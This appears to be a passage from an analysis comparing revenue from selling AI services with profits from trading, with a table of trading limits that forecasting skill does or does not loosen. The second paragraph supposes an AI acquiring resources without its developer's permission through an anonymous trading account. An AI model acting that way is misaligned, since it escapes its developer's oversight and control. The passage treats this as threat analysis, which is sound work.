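Selling services has an advantage over trading because sales can keep growing. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue for last year above $20 billion. If that figure has since reached $70 billion, it has grown by nearly 0.7% per trading day for about nine months, starting from a level that most trading strategies never reach. Customers also have a reason to keep paying for useful software, unlike traders who keep losing to the same opponent.

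Selling an AI system's work also has limits. Each new customer requires more computing power, while the same forecast can support a $10,000 trade or a $10 million one. Rivals also force prices down. And as Grace argues, the money from an AI system's work is likely to go to its human owners rather than to the system. That would matter to an AI trying to acquire resources without its developer's permission. Such an AI might find an anonymous trading account easier to run than a software business.

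### Limits that skill loosens and limits it leaves alone

Greater skill at prediction would help most with obstacles that come from ignorance, and much less with those that depend on other people's choices, the amount of money in the market, or events that are not yet determined.

| Limit | Effect of much greater forecasting skill |
|---|---|
| Finding mispricings | Loosens it, up to an unknown ceiling |
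| Judging the right bet size | Loosens it, because the forecaster knows its true edge more accurately |
| Alpha decay | Loosens it if new patterns turn up faster than rivals copy old ones |
| Raising outside capital | Loosens it, because a convincing record takes months instead of years |
| Shares on offer near the current price | Leaves it alone |
| Assets that nobody can sell short, such as individual houses | Leaves it alone |
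| Refusals by bookmakers, brokers and lenders | Leaves it alone, or makes it worse |
| Currency controls, trading bans and disclosure rules | Leaves it alone |
| Truly random events | Leaves it alone |

Price impact and survival belong partly in both groups. An order of a given size costs a skilled trader as much as anyone else, but a larger edge can justify a larger order. Skill can also help a trader avoid crowded positions, but it can't stop a lender from demanding early repayment.

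A skilled forecaster could also avoid some of the fixed limits by choosing where to trade. Someone who foresees a fall in house prices in one town can't sell those houses short, but may be able to bet against a listed company that builds them. The profit then depends on how closely the company's shares follow local house prices and how many shares other investors will lend.
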